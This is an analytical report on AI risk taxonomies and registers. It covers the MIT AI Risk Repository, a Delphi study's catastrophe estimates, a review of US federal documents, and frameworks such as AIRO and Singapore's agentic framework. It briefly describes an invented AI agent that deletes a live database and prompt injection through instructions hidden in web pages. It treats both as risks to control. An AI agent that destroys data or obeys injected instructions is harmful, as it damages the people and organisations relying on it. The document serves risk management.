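Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) built the database described in *The AI risk repository* by searching academic literature, asking experts for documents their search had missed, and recording each risk as its original authors had presented it. They define an AI risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" connected with developing or deploying AI. When they sorted the entries, they set aside 87 that didn't fit this definition. One was "governance - regulation", from a framework with no explanation of how regulation was a risk.

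An earlier version of *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) found two types of framework. Some classified risks by cause, such as when a system becomes dangerous or whether anyone intended it. Others classified them by hazard or harm. The paper gives "Diffusion of responsibility" as an example of the first type and "Noisy Training Data" as an example of the second, and reports that the two types would not fit into each other. But noisy data is a driver, because it does harm only by making a model's mistakes more likely. The frameworks that classified risks by hazard or harm therefore already contained causes.

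The team therefore made two classifications. The Causal Taxonomy records whether a person or an AI system caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. The Domain Taxonomy sorts the 24 subdomains into seven groups, such as "Misinformation" and "Privacy and security". According to the paper's abstract, this second taxonomy classifies risks by their effects.

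Neither classification separates hazards, drivers and missing safeguards. The Causal Taxonomy would probably give the same codes to a race between developers and to weak regulation, since both come from human decisions and have mostly unintended results. The Domain Taxonomy includes causes because the team expanded a list of effects to fit the entries in its database. The original 2022 list, by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, covered six areas of risk from language models. Many entries did not fit any of them, including those about system failures, competition and poor governance, so the team added new headings.

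### The 24 subdomains by kind

The sorting below applies the terms defined at the start, and Slattery and colleagues might disagree with it. Some of the names are shortened.

| Kind | Clear cases | Doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Dangerous capabilities | AI pursuing its own goals; lack of capability or robustness; unequal performance across groups; multi-agent risks |
| Event or harm | Discrimination; toxic content; loss of privacy; disinformation and surveillance; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams; loss of human agency; inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human effort; environmental harm | False information; loss of consensus reality; power centralisation; AI welfare |
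| Risk driver | Competitive dynamics | Lack of transparency; overreliance and unsafe use |
| Missing safeguard | Governance failure | Security vulnerabilities and attacks |

"Competitive dynamics" is the easiest cause to classify because its definition describes a risk driver. It covers developers or states that race to build and use AI, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems".

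"Governance failure" means that regulation and oversight fail to keep pace with AI. Like the entry "lack of human oversight", it names a weak safeguard but not the event it should prevent.

"Lack of transparency or interpretability" is harder to classify. Opacity is usually a driver, because it weakens safeguards. But if a hospital wants its diagnostic model to explain each result so that a doctor can check it, and the model can't, then the explanation is a missing safeguard in that hospital's risk register.

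Most of the other doubtful cases have definitions that cover more than one part. "Overreliance" includes trusting a system in a medical emergency, which lets its errors go unchecked, and emotional dependence, which is a harm. "Security vulnerabilities and attacks" covers both flaws, which do nothing until someone exploits them, and the attacks themselves. An AI system that pursues its own goals may only have a dangerous tendency, or may already be acting on it. "Unequal performance" covers both a model that works badly for some groups and the unequal outcomes for people in those groups. Interacting AI agents can be a source of harm when they collude, or a driver when one agent's mistake spreads to the others.

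False information, the loss of a shared reality and the concentration of power can each be a harm or a driver, depending on who owns the risk register. "AI welfare" is defined as a set of ethical considerations about AI systems that might be sentient. The possible harm is to the systems themselves, but the definition doesn't include what would happen to them.

### How the Delphi study scored the list

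In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and may then change their own answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method to rank the 24 subdomains. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and held three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

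The experts scored severity only for subdomains they knew about. On the panel, 163 people claimed expertise in transparency, 68 in competitive dynamics and 34 in environmental harm, so the scores for different subdomains come from different groups.

For each heading, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur by late 2030. The scale covered ten areas of harm, including these two:

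| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

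A loss of $50 billion falls into no severity level, because the researchers raised the threshold for catastrophe after a pilot test and left a gap below it. They also acknowledge that the same level may not mean equal severity across areas of harm. A permanent authoritarian takeover and a million deaths both count as catastrophic, but the takeover might be closer in severity to a hundred million deaths.

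Each expert did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The researchers kept the second description short to avoid steering the answers, and accept that experts may have imagined different policies.

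These were the five headings with the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Heading | Kind | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Hazard | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | Driver | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Event | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
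| Power centralisation | Harm (doubtful) | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | Event (doubtful) | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The order of the five means little, since only 0.05 points separate the first from the last and the intervals overlap. More importantly, the list mixes a property of AI models, a condition in the industry, an attack and a change in society. Each has a percentage in the same column, which makes them look like five alternatives.

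In a separate question, all the experts chose the three headings that concerned them most, and this produced a different list. The top five were weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, disinformation, loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities. Competitive dynamics was not among them. Perhaps people think first of what might happen and only later of what makes it likely, but the lists may also differ because different groups answered the two questions.

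### What a driver's score means

The 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks is an estimate of how likely people are to cause a catastrophe by using AI in these ways. The 16.6% for competitive dynamics is less clear, because competition has to act through some event, and each expert must decide which events to include and how much of each to attribute to competition.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a catastrophic cyberattack by 2030, and competition plays some part in three-quarters of the possible cases, for example because a developer shortened a safety test. Without competition, the chance would fall only to 15%, because many of the attackers would have found another way. Two experts who agree on all of this could still interpret a question about the risk from competition differently. One might count every catastrophe in which competition plays a part and answer 15%, while the other might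 count only those that would not happen without competition and answer 5%.

The experts' written comments suggest that they counted harms in different ways. One wrote that a lack of transparency was not a meaningful risk to society "in itself" and that other headings captured its effects better, but still gave it a low chance of harm because it contributed to those effects. Another expert, scoring the same heading, pointed to deaths from misdiagnosis by systems that nobody could understand.

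An expert who put the chance of catastrophe from governance failure at 40% called it "a direct cause of other harms", especially unsafe deployment and races between developers. The expert's example was autonomous weapons that spread beyond where a state meant to use them. Such a catastrophe could count towards governance failure, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks.

Other experts objected to the headings more directly. One called competitive dynamics "upstream" of many other risks, and another described multi-agent systems as "more a catalyst" than a risk of their own. Saeri and colleagues published only a few comments on each heading, chosen partly because they represented views shared by several experts, so we can't tell how common these objections were.

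The 21.0% for weapons and 16.6% for competition therefore don't show that weapons deserve more money. The chance of an attack may already include the effect of competition, in which case reducing competition would lower both figures. A government also can't use the 16.6% to work out how many catastrophes it would prevent by ending the race. The score does show that people who study competition expect it to contribute to a good deal of serious harm, which is a reason to find out which events it affects most.

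### Why competitive dynamics fell to 7%

Comparing the same heading across scenarios is safer than comparing different headings. An expert who interpreted a heading broadly under business as usual probably did the same under pragmatic mitigations, so the fall from 16.6% to 7% is more informative than the gap between competition and weapons.

The estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell unusually far, by more than half, compared with a little over 40% each for dangerous capabilities and weapons. It also dropped below 10%, while the estimates for those two and power centralisation did not.

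Saeri and colleagues offer three possible reasons why some scores fell further than others. The experts may think that some risks are easier to reduce, measures may already be under way, or a score that starts higher may have more room to fall. Saeri and colleagues can't tell which applies. The last reason doesn't explain the drop for competitive dynamics well, because its score started about five points below the one for dangerous capabilities and the two fell by roughly the same amount.

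One expert thought competition was easy to reduce because developers could, with some encouragement from government, jointly own an insurance company that set minimum safety standards and policed its members. The expert was less sure about competition between countries.

But the figure can't show whether the panel expected less competition or better protection from its effects. A law requiring every developer to run the same tests might prevent many of the accidents that competition causes without reducing the competition itself. Either change would lower the score, but a ministry would need different policies for each.

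The two scenarios also make governance failure difficult to score. For weapons and cyberattacks, the pragmatic mitigations scenario adds safeguards and leaves the event the same, much like the step from current to residual risk in a register. But governance failure is itself a lack of safeguards, so an expert scoring it under pragmatic mitigations has to imagine governments that make sensible efforts and fail to govern at the same time.

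### Overlap and the chance of any catastrophe

In a supplement on their methods, Saeri and colleagues write that they designed the taxonomy to be mutually exclusive, so that no risk would belong under two headings. Slattery and colleagues, several of whom worked on both papers, say that the headings are not mutually exclusive and that they put each entry under the most relevant one. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge the overlap in the limitations section of the Delphi paper, where they write that the taxonomy "forced distinct labels" on risks that overlap or interact. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

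For example, one expert commented that criminals were selling AI tools that find software flaws, write malicious code and personalise attacks. The supplement prints this observation three times, under security vulnerabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and fraud.

Overlap matters most for the study's main result, that 18 of the 24 headings had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years under business as usual. If these were 18 independent risks of 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. If they were largely the same few catastrophes under different names, the chance could be as low as 21.5%, the highest single score. The researchers warn against reading the result as a high chance that some catastrophe will happen, because they did not ask for that joint probability and they expect the outcomes to be correlated.

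The individual percentages may also be unreliable. The panelists were specialists in AI risk rather than people with a record of accurate forecasts, and those who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Even proven forecasters would have to guess what to include in a driver's score.

### Governance failure in federal documents

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) checks 684 federal documents about AI for coverage of the same 24 headings. The documents date from January 2020 to January 2026 and include both proposed and enacted laws. A language model scored each document on each heading: 1 if the document didn't mention the risk, 2 if it mentioned the risk briefly without specific measures, and 3 if it clearly described measures and procedures.

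Governance failure needed a special rule because every document concerns governance in some way, so a generous reader could find governance failure in all of them. A document that describes an oversight body counts as covering governance failure only if it also explains how that body might fail or become ineffective.

The rule is sensible, but it is needed only because a missing safeguard is treated as a risk. A law against AI-assisted fraud is easy to tell apart from the fraud itself. A law that creates an oversight body is a response to a lack of oversight, so the model has to distinguish describing that gap from filling it. To earn the top score, a document should also describe measures against failing governance. A bow-tie team has a similar problem when it looks for a safeguard against not having a safeguard.

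Even with the rule, 267 documents mentioned governance failure, and 107 of them received the top score, more than for any other heading. Competitive dynamics appeared in 251 documents, but only 41 covered them well. Lack of transparency appeared in 163, and 72 covered it well. Hung and colleagues wrote no similar note for competition, although a bill urging the United States to outpace China could mention the race without treating it as a danger. Their general rule that a document must address the risk itself should exclude such a bill if the language model applied it strictly.

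The Repository places competitive dynamics and governance failure in its group of socioeconomic and environmental harms. The group's other four headings, power centralisation, inequality, the devaluation of human work, and environmental harm, each appear in 16 to 38 documents. Anyone who counted the group as a whole would think that federal documents often discuss these harms. Hung and colleagues avoid this mistake by noting that the two causes, competitive dynamics and governance failure, have more to do with the safety of AI systems.

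Mixing risks, drivers and missing safeguards could distort their comparison of industries more. They combine all 24 headings, with equal weight, into one score for the gap between how vulnerable the Delphi panel judged an industry to be and how much attention it receives. A bank's vulnerability to fraud may therefore count twice, under fraud and under the governance failure that allowed it. Finance and healthcare have the largest gaps when the score includes how detailed the coverage is, and this may well remain true without the double counting. The researchers caution that the documents leave out general banking and health laws, so a large gap doesn't prove that an industry lacks rules.

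### The case for a broad catalogue

The Repository aims to record what other people have called risks. Reclassifying every entry would have prevented readers from using it to see how the 74 frameworks differ, and they would have had to trust the team's interpretation. The Repository did apply some limits, excluding 87 entries. A stricter test would have removed many more, and the doubtful cases above suggest that careful people would have disagreed about which ones.

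A broad list also helps people notice what they have missed. The frameworks covered 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, and none covered more than 20. Only 7% mentioned multi-agent risks. In the 2025 edition of the database, competitive dynamics appeared in 21% of the documents, so a company that relied on one framework would probably have missed them. A catalogue that included only effects would have left out competitive dynamics, as the 2022 list did.

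Policymakers also need to see drivers, since they can change the incentives behind them. In the Delphi study, experts also judged who should be responsible for dealing with each heading, and for most headings they chose the developers of general-purpose models and governance bodies. This question is more useful here than the severity ranking because it makes as much sense for a driver as for an event. Saeri and colleagues point out that the same competition discourages developers from being careful and tempts them to press for weaker rules, so it may weaken both of the groups with the most responsibility.

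These are good reasons to keep drivers and missing safeguards in a catalogue, but not to score them as if they were events. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* presents the Repository as an overview, a common frame of reference and a way to find relevant risks and research. None of these uses requires every heading to be the same kind of thing. Slattery and colleagues say that the database doesn't capture likelihood, severity or interactions between risks. Mixing different kinds of heading becomes a problem when someone turns the catalogue into a ranking, which they recommend for future work.

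A later survey could keep all 24 headings but ask about the causes differently. It could ask how far the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack would fall if developers were under no pressure to release first, rather than how likely competition is to lead to catastrophe. Experts would then be estimating the same quantity, and a government could compare the answer with the effect of better network security. The drawback is the number of questions. Pairing the five drivers and missing safeguards in the sorting above with the 14 events and harms gives 70 pairs, and Saeri and colleagues already worried about asking too much of their panel. The organisers would have to choose a few pairs in advance, and so decide which connections matter before the experts have given their views.

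## AI frameworks that keep the parts apart

The MIT Repository sorts existing descriptions of risks. Some frameworks instead give the writer separate fields to fill in, such as one for the source of a risk and another for its consequence. This should stop a team from ranking a cause against its own effect. The five frameworks below each divide a risk differently, and each has at least one field that accepts several kinds of item.

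### ISO/IEC 23894 and its broad "risk source"

ISO/IEC 23894 (2023), the international standard that gives guidance on managing AI risk, takes its definitions from ISO's general risk standards, including ISO 31073 (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, 2026). Ziosi and colleagues describe risk identification in these standards as a search for risk sources, possible events, controls and consequences.

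The invented company's entry fits these four slots fairly well. The deletion is the event, customers leaving would be a consequence, and the slot for controls is empty. The agent's access and its unclear instructions both go under risk sources, because ISO defines that term broadly.

Annex B of the standard lists common risk sources for AI, including a lack of transparency and the complexity of a system's environment. In this report's terms, both are usually drivers. A complex environment contains more situations that the designers did not foresee, so the system makes more mistakes. At the company, two databases with nearly identical names would be a small example. Annex B also lists the level of automation, which may be part of the hazard when an agent can act alone.

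This mixing does little harm to the ranking, because the team estimates the likelihood of the event and not of each source. It matters more when the owner has to respond, because a single column of "risk sources" doesn't show which ones someone could remove. The company can remove one source by withdrawing the agent's access, but the maker of a self-driving car can't remove the complexity of a city street, so it has to limit where the car drives or add safeguards.

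Ziosi and colleagues add that the standard mainly addresses narrow AI, meaning systems built for a limited task. A company that uses a general-purpose model should therefore treat the annex as a starting point and expect to find sources it doesn't list.

### AIRO and Uber's identity check

The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) divides the ISO vocabulary more finely. An ontology here is a formal list of kinds of things, called classes, and the links between them, which software can search. Golpayegani and colleagues built AIRO to help companies document high-risk systems under the EU AI Act. It has 56 classes, 61 types of link between them, and three properties that hold plain values such as dates.

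A companion vocabulary, VAIR, supplies 402 terms that are more specific. The largest group, with 118 terms, describes the purposes of AI systems, and only 80 terms describe risk. The risk terms cover causes in much more detail than effects, with 44 for risk sources but only four for consequences, five for impacts and seven for the areas that an impact may affect. The other 20 are for controls.

Golpayegani and colleagues test the classes on three cases. One is a check that Uber used to confirm that only the registered driver was using an account. The driver's phone took a photograph, and a face-recognition system compared it with the driver's stored identity. If the system failed to recognise someone twice in a row, Uber ended the contract and the person lost their driver and vehicle licences. Several drivers, particularly members of ethnic minorities, lost their work unfairly.

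The right-hand column below applies AIRO's definitions to this account. The control in the last row is invented.

| Class | Meaning in AIRO | Uber's identity check |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source | Something that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination | A model that recognises drivers from some ethnic groups less reliably |
| Vulnerability | A property that leaves a system or one of its parts open to a risk source | A rule that treats two failed checks as proof |
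| Risk | A state of uncertainty that could lead to harm | The model might fail twice to recognise the registered driver |
| Consequence | The direct outcome, which affects objectives | Uber dismisses a driver who has done nothing wrong |
| Impact | The effect of the consequence on people, society or the environment | The driver loses their living, and members of minorities suffer this more often |
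| Risk control | A measure that detects, reduces or removes a source, risk, consequence or impact | A person compares the photographs before any dismissal |

Separating consequence from impact makes it possible to record the driver's own loss, whereas under ISO 31073 Uber could record only the setback to its business. Golpayegani and colleagues separated the two because critics objected that ISO's documents focus on the organisation, while the AI Act aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

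AIRO handles the event less well. ISO defines a consequence as the outcome of an event, but Golpayegani and colleagues replaced "event" with "risk", which they consider more accurate. The change seems to make the definition less accurate, because a risk is only a possibility and has no outcome until something happens. In the table, "the model might fail twice" has to serve as both the risk and the event. A company that later wanted to record an actual dismissal would have to distinguish it from a possible one.

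The first two rows also depend on who fills them in. Another analyst could call the model's poor recognition of some faces the vulnerability, since it is a property of a component, and bad lighting the risk source, and both versions would fit the definitions. AIRO's software rules would even allow the same item in both classes. An automatic checker flagged that the classes were not declared mutually exclusive, and Golpayegani and colleagues left most of them that way because some classes can share members. That is reasonable for a flexible tool, but if a regulator counted "vulnerabilities" across many companies, the totals would partly reflect how people had sorted the items.

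AIRO has a separate class for hazards, which are one type of risk source alongside threats. A careful user could therefore record the check's power to end a contract as the hazard and keep the model's uneven accuracy separate, but AIRO does not require this.

#### Where AIRO puts a safeguard that doesn't work

AIRO has a core class for controls but none for controls that are missing or failing. VioGén, another of the three cases, shows why this matters. Spanish police use the system to estimate how likely a victim of gender violence is to be assaulted again by the same person, and the score helps determine whether the victim receives police protection. The score depends on a questionnaire, and victims may find the questions ambiguous or have to answer them at a bad moment.

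Officers could raise the score if they thought it was too low. According to an external audit that Golpayegani and colleagues cite, they mostly trusted the system, even when there were warning signs. The officers' power to raise the score is a control in AIRO's sense, but their excessive trust degraded it. An analyst could record that trust as another risk source or a vulnerability. The database would then store the control and the reason it fails separately, and somebody would have to link them. A bow-tie diagram makes that link by attaching the degradation factor to the safeguard.

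The third case is Proctify, an invented tool that watches students through their webcams during online exams and alerts an instructor to suspicious behaviour. Golpayegani and colleagues print an excerpt of its record, which lists a risk of inaccuracy for darker skin and "bias testing" as a control. The inaccuracy is a driver of an event that the entry leaves out, such as an instructor wrongly accusing a student of cheating. The testing isn't quite a control, because it may reveal the inaccuracy but doesn't stop a false alarm from reaching the instructor. The excerpt also attaches the control to the whole system, so it doesn't show which risk the testing is meant to reduce.

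Separate classes offer one way to find missing safeguards. Software could search the database for every risk that has no control attached and send the list to the people responsible. Golpayegani and colleagues already use such searches to produce documents for the AI Act. A risk may have no control attached because nobody has built one or because nobody has recorded it, so a person still has to check. The search would also miss VioGén and Proctify, because each has a control on record.

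Golpayegani and colleagues found 63 studies that cited their earlier paper on AIRO. Of these, 22 reused the ontology in some form, and IBM's researchers built it into a tool for cataloguing AI risks, which shows that other people find the classes useful. The three worked cases show that the classes can describe quite different systems, but they don't show whether two people would describe the same system in the same way. Researchers could test this by giving several analysts the Uber account and comparing their tables.

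### Singapore's framework for AI agents

The Agentic Risk and Capability Framework comes from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, and covers AI agents like the invented company's. According to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*, Singapore's guidance on agents refers readers to the framework for sample controls, so the framework's wording may reach many organisations.

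Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, explain how to build an entry from three parts:

- The element is where the risk starts. It can be a component of the agent, such as its language model, tools, instructions or memory. It can also be part of the system's design, such as permissions or monitoring, or a capability, meaning a type of action that the system can carry out by itself.
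- The failure mode is how things go wrong. Either the agent fails, somebody manipulates it from outside, or a tool or other resource malfunctions.
- The hazard is the resulting impact. There are nine categories, four for security and five for safety, ranging from corrupted data to discriminatory content.

In its third part, Singapore's framework uses "hazard" in almost the opposite sense to ISO/IEC Guide 51, where the word means a potential source of harm. The framework treats the agent's power to change live data as a capability, and therefore an element, and the damage to the data as the hazard.

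Khoo and colleagues note that some combinations make no sense, such as a tool malfunction in the agent's instructions. They advise organisations to keep only the risks that research or real cases support. They also describe separating failure modes from hazards as a rough aid to finding risks, so it would be unfair to expect a strict classification.

#### One entry with its controls

One of the framework's entries closely matches the invented company's. The first four rows below follow Khoo and colleagues, and the controls are those GovTech Singapore publishes on the framework's website.

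| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | "Overwriting or deleting database tables or files" |
| Element | The capability to manage files and data |
| Failure mode | Agent failure or external manipulation |
| Hazard | Security, in the categories of data and applications |
| Controls | Give the agent no write access to tables unless it strictly needs it; require human approval for any change; avoid giving the agent broad or lasting access to file locations |

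This is a good entry because it names an event that investigators could examine. It also treats a mistake by the agent and an attack from outside as two routes to the same event, much as a bow-tie diagram would. The first control removes the hazard by taking away the agent's power to change the data, which is the option that safety engineers try first.

But all three controls act before the deletion. The website lists measures that would limit the harm afterwards, such as a second copy of the database that stays unchanged for a set time, under a separate entry about deleting "required files". A company that looked up only the database entry would build the approval step and might not think of the backup. The paper's draft register avoids this by combining files and databases in one entry, whose controls include keeping earlier versions so that staff can undo a mistake.

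The entry also leaves out the people harmed. It lists the "data" and "applications" that the deletion damages, but not the fictional company's customers. The team has to add them when it scores the impact, although Khoo and colleagues ask it to consider the setting, the use and the sensitivity of the data.

They show the scoring with an invented agent called Vibe Coder, which builds simple web applications for people who can't program. They give the deletion an impact of 3 out of 5, because the agent works only in a test environment, and a likelihood of 4, because similar tools have deleted data before. The imagined company addresses any risk that scores at least 3 on both scales, so it has to apply the controls. An agent with access to live customer records should get a higher impact score.

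The evidence cited for an entry may cover only one of its failure modes. For this entry, GovTech Singapore's *Capability Risks*, which gives a source for each risk, cites a study of attackers who trick a web application's language model into writing harmful database commands. The study is evidence for failures caused by external manipulation, but it can't be used to estimate how often the invented company's agent will misread a task.

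#### How drivers and missing safeguards get in

The draft register has 46 entries, and not all of them are events. One is "Vague or underspecified instructions", the same driver as in the invented example. Others are missing safeguards, such as "Lack of input sanitisation", meaning that nothing checks and cleans the text that passes between the agent and its tools. Their inclusion may seem surprising, because each entry is supposed to combine an element, a failure mode and a hazard.

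They passed because the framework counts some safeguards as elements. Permissions and monitoring are parts of a system's design, and the third failure mode includes resources that are "inadequate". Weak monitoring therefore counts as an element that fails, and its description can always mention some harm that follows. A writer using the three parts has to describe a chain from source to result, but can name the entry after any link in that chain.

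Khoo and colleagues also assess a second imagined agent, Researcher, which searches the web and writes reports. One of its risks is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page that the agent reads. They rate this 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood. They give the same scores to the lack of input sanitisation, reasoning that it makes such attacks easier. The register therefore lists the attack and the missing defence as two separately scored risks, although much of the danger is the same.

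The duplicate does less harm here than it would in a register that adds up losses, because Khoo and colleagues compare each entry with a threshold and never total the scores. It mainly makes the list longer. Khoo and colleagues also accept that the same control may appear under several risks.

A threshold could do more harm when it is applied to a driver. In the Researcher example, vague instructions score 1 on both scales and drop out, which is sensible because the agent confirms its plan with the user, who can run the request again. But a team that scores a driver separately from the events it contributes to might give it a low score for that reason alone. The invented company could then overlook its unclear instructions, even though clearer ones would prevent most of the destructive commands.

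The whole procedure cuts Researcher's list from 38 applicable risks to ten, which require 17 controls. These figures need some caution because parts of the paper don't fully agree. The ten include entries numbered 53 and 54, although the draft register ends at 46. They also omit the lack of input sanitisation, which an appendix marks as relevant. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the framework empirically.

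*ARCvisor* (2025) recommends that organisations store such a register in a form that software can read, so that teams can check and update their risks automatically as agents change. This would save a lot of work, but software would also apply any misplaced entry to every new agent, so a person needs to check the sorting first.

### The EU code's risks and their sources

The other two frameworks deal with the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers systemic risks, which can affect the public or society on a large scale. Every developer covered by the chapter has to assess four of these risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

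The Code lists the sources of these risks separately. They include a model's capabilities (what it can do), its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do, such as use a tool). They also include the context, such as how many people use the model.

An earlier example concerned a criminal group that uses a model to shut down a hospital's network. Under the Code, the parts could go in these places:

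| Part of the Code | In the hospital example |
|---|---|
| Specified systemic risk | Cyber offence |
| Capability | The model can find and exploit software flaws |
| Propensity | The model tends to help when an attacker disguises the request |
| Affordance | The model can run programs and connect to other computers |
| Context | Anyone can open an account |

This arrangement avoids listing "dangerous capabilities" as a risk. It treats a capability as a source of risk, which the developer has to connect to one of the named risks. It also separates capability from propensity, which a team can easily confuse. A model that can write an attack but nearly always refuses has the capability but little of the propensity, so better safety training might help little more than limiting its tools would.

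The four risks are named as categories rather than events, so the developer has to write a full scenario for "cyber offence" before estimating anything. Until then, the table doesn't include the patients who miss urgent treatment.

The Code includes missing safeguards in its list of affordances and other sources of risk, which covers the level of human oversight and a lack of adequate security for the developer's infrastructure. Poor security does no harm by itself, but it might let a criminal group steal the model and remove its protections. A developer could reasonably want a reminder of this when looking for risks, but when choosing safeguards it should record weak security under the path to harm that better security would block. Otherwise, it may describe the same gap as both a source to study and a measure to add.

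The Code and Singapore's framework also use "capability" differently. Khoo and colleagues mean an action that a system can carry out with the tools and resources it has, and they call the tools and permissions affordances. By their definition, the invented company's agent has the capability to delete live data only because the company gave it access. Under the Code, the capability is the model's skill at writing database commands, and the access is an affordance. A developer following the Code could therefore truthfully report that a model's capabilities had not changed since last year, even if customers had given it far more access.

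### The Shanghai and Concordia framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published the first version of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and version 2.0 in July 2026. The first version divides a threat into the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability.

In the hospital example, the deployment environment is a public service that anyone can join. The threat source is the criminal group, and the enabling capability is the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws. The developer could respond to each part differently, by checking who opens an account, watching for signs of organised crime, or trying to keep the model from learning the skill. Separating the parts also lets a team reuse some of its analysis. If the developer offered the model only to vetted security firms, the capability would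 stay the same, but the environment would change and the criminal group would find it harder to get access.

Giving the attacker a separate slot is an advantage over a list of model properties. The invented company could use it to distinguish a stranger who hides an order in a support message from an agent that accidentally misreads a task. The accident is harder to place because nobody intends harm. The team would probably have to name the agent's tendency to make mistakes as the threat source, which would put it in a different slot from the agent's skills, even though both belong to the same model.

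The deployment environment is the broadest of the three parts. In the deletion case, it would have to include the agent's access to the live database, which is part of the hazard; the unclear instructions, which are a driver; and the lack of an approval step, which is a missing safeguard. A team could separate these by dividing the deployment environment into what the agent can reach, what makes mistakes more common and what would stop them.

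The three parts describe how harm could come about, so a register also needs columns for the event and the harm to the hospital's patients. Without them, a reader could learn that criminals might use a capable model on an open service, but not what they might do with it.

### Where each framework puts the parts

The table translates the five frameworks into this report's terms. Some placements are judgement calls, especially where a framework's slot could hold several kinds of item.

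| Framework | Hazards | Drivers | Missing safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Risk sources | Risk sources | Risk sources, or a gap in the controls |
| AIRO | A "hazard" class within risk sources | Risk sources or vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities, or a risk with no control attached |
| Singapore's framework | Elements, mainly capabilities | Elements, but sometimes entries of their own | Entries of their own, or recommended controls that nobody has adopted |
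| EU Code of Practice | Capabilities and affordances | Propensities, affordances and context | Affordances and context |
| Shanghai and Concordia, version 1.0 | Enabling capability, with access under deployment environment | Mostly deployment environment | Deployment environment |

All five frameworks have a place for hazards, but none has one reserved for missing safeguards. This is fairly reasonable, because a safeguard is missing only in relation to an event it should prevent or limit, and people writing a general framework can't know which events a company faces. The company can add its own column for missing safeguards beside each event.

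The differences in wording cause more trouble when an organisation combines registers. Suppose a bank uses Singapore's framework for its agents and AIRO for its other systems, and merges the two registers by matching column names. Under "hazard", the first register has corrupted data and the second has an AI system's power to reject loan applicants. The merged column would mix results with sources, even though each team filled in its register correctly.

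## How separation changes a mitigation plan

The invented company's register now has one entry, which lists a hazard, a risk driver and two missing safeguards. The company would have to address each of the four separately, and it would need a different way to check that each was done.

### What each part calls for

| | Hazard | Risk driver | Missing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Remove or limit it | Weaken it | Build it, test it and maintain it |
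| At the company | Withdraw permission to change data from tasks that don't need it | Give staff templates for describing tasks | Set up a backup |
| Likely owner | The manager who decides what the agent is for | The manager of the staff who write the instructions | The engineer who runs the database |
| Measure of progress | Share of tasks with permission to change data | Share of tasks with unclear instructions | Share of trial restorations that succeed |
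| Proof of completion | A test command from a restricted task fails | The share stays below an agreed level for several months | The restored records match the originals, and someone has booked the next trial |

Removing a hazard is the mitigation a company can come closest to finishing. An agent without permission to change a table can't change it, however badly someone words the task. The test is still worth repeating, because an engineer may restore the permission to fix an urgent problem and forget to withdraw it.

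A risk driver rarely goes away completely. For example, the share of unclear tasks gradually rises as new staff arrive and busy people skip parts of the template. The driver's owner therefore needs a target level to maintain more than they need a completion date.

A missing safeguard can be marked as fixed long before it works. The company might buy backup software, close the entry and discover a year later that nobody can restore the records. Mining companies have had a similar problem. According to the International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM), as reported in the trade publication Mining Technology, accidents often happen even though people understand the risks, because "controls were not always effectively implemented".

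ICMM's *Health and Safety Critical Control Management Good Practice Guide* (2022) sets out a nine-step procedure for critical controls, the safeguards that matter most for preventing or limiting a serious accident. A company chooses these controls, defines how well each must perform and makes someone accountable for it. It then checks the controls at each site and responds when one falls short. The guide's definition of verification, quoted by Wolters Kluwer (2022), is checking whether a control meets its performance requirements in practice. By that standard, a company would verify its backups by successfully restoring data from them, because an invoice for backup software doesn't show that the backups work.

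*Preventing unwanted events critical controls*, a paper on how mining companies have applied the guidance, distinguishes active from reactive monitoring. Active monitoring finds weak controls before an incident, while reactive monitoring finds them in the investigation afterwards. Both are necessary, but a company that only counted lost records would not learn that its backup was broken until it needed to restore them.

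ICMM published a new edition in 2026 that draws on ten years of its members' experience, according to *ICMM unveils updated safety framework for global mining operations* (2026). Ten years of use suggests that companies find the procedure workable, but doesn't show how many accidents it has prevented.

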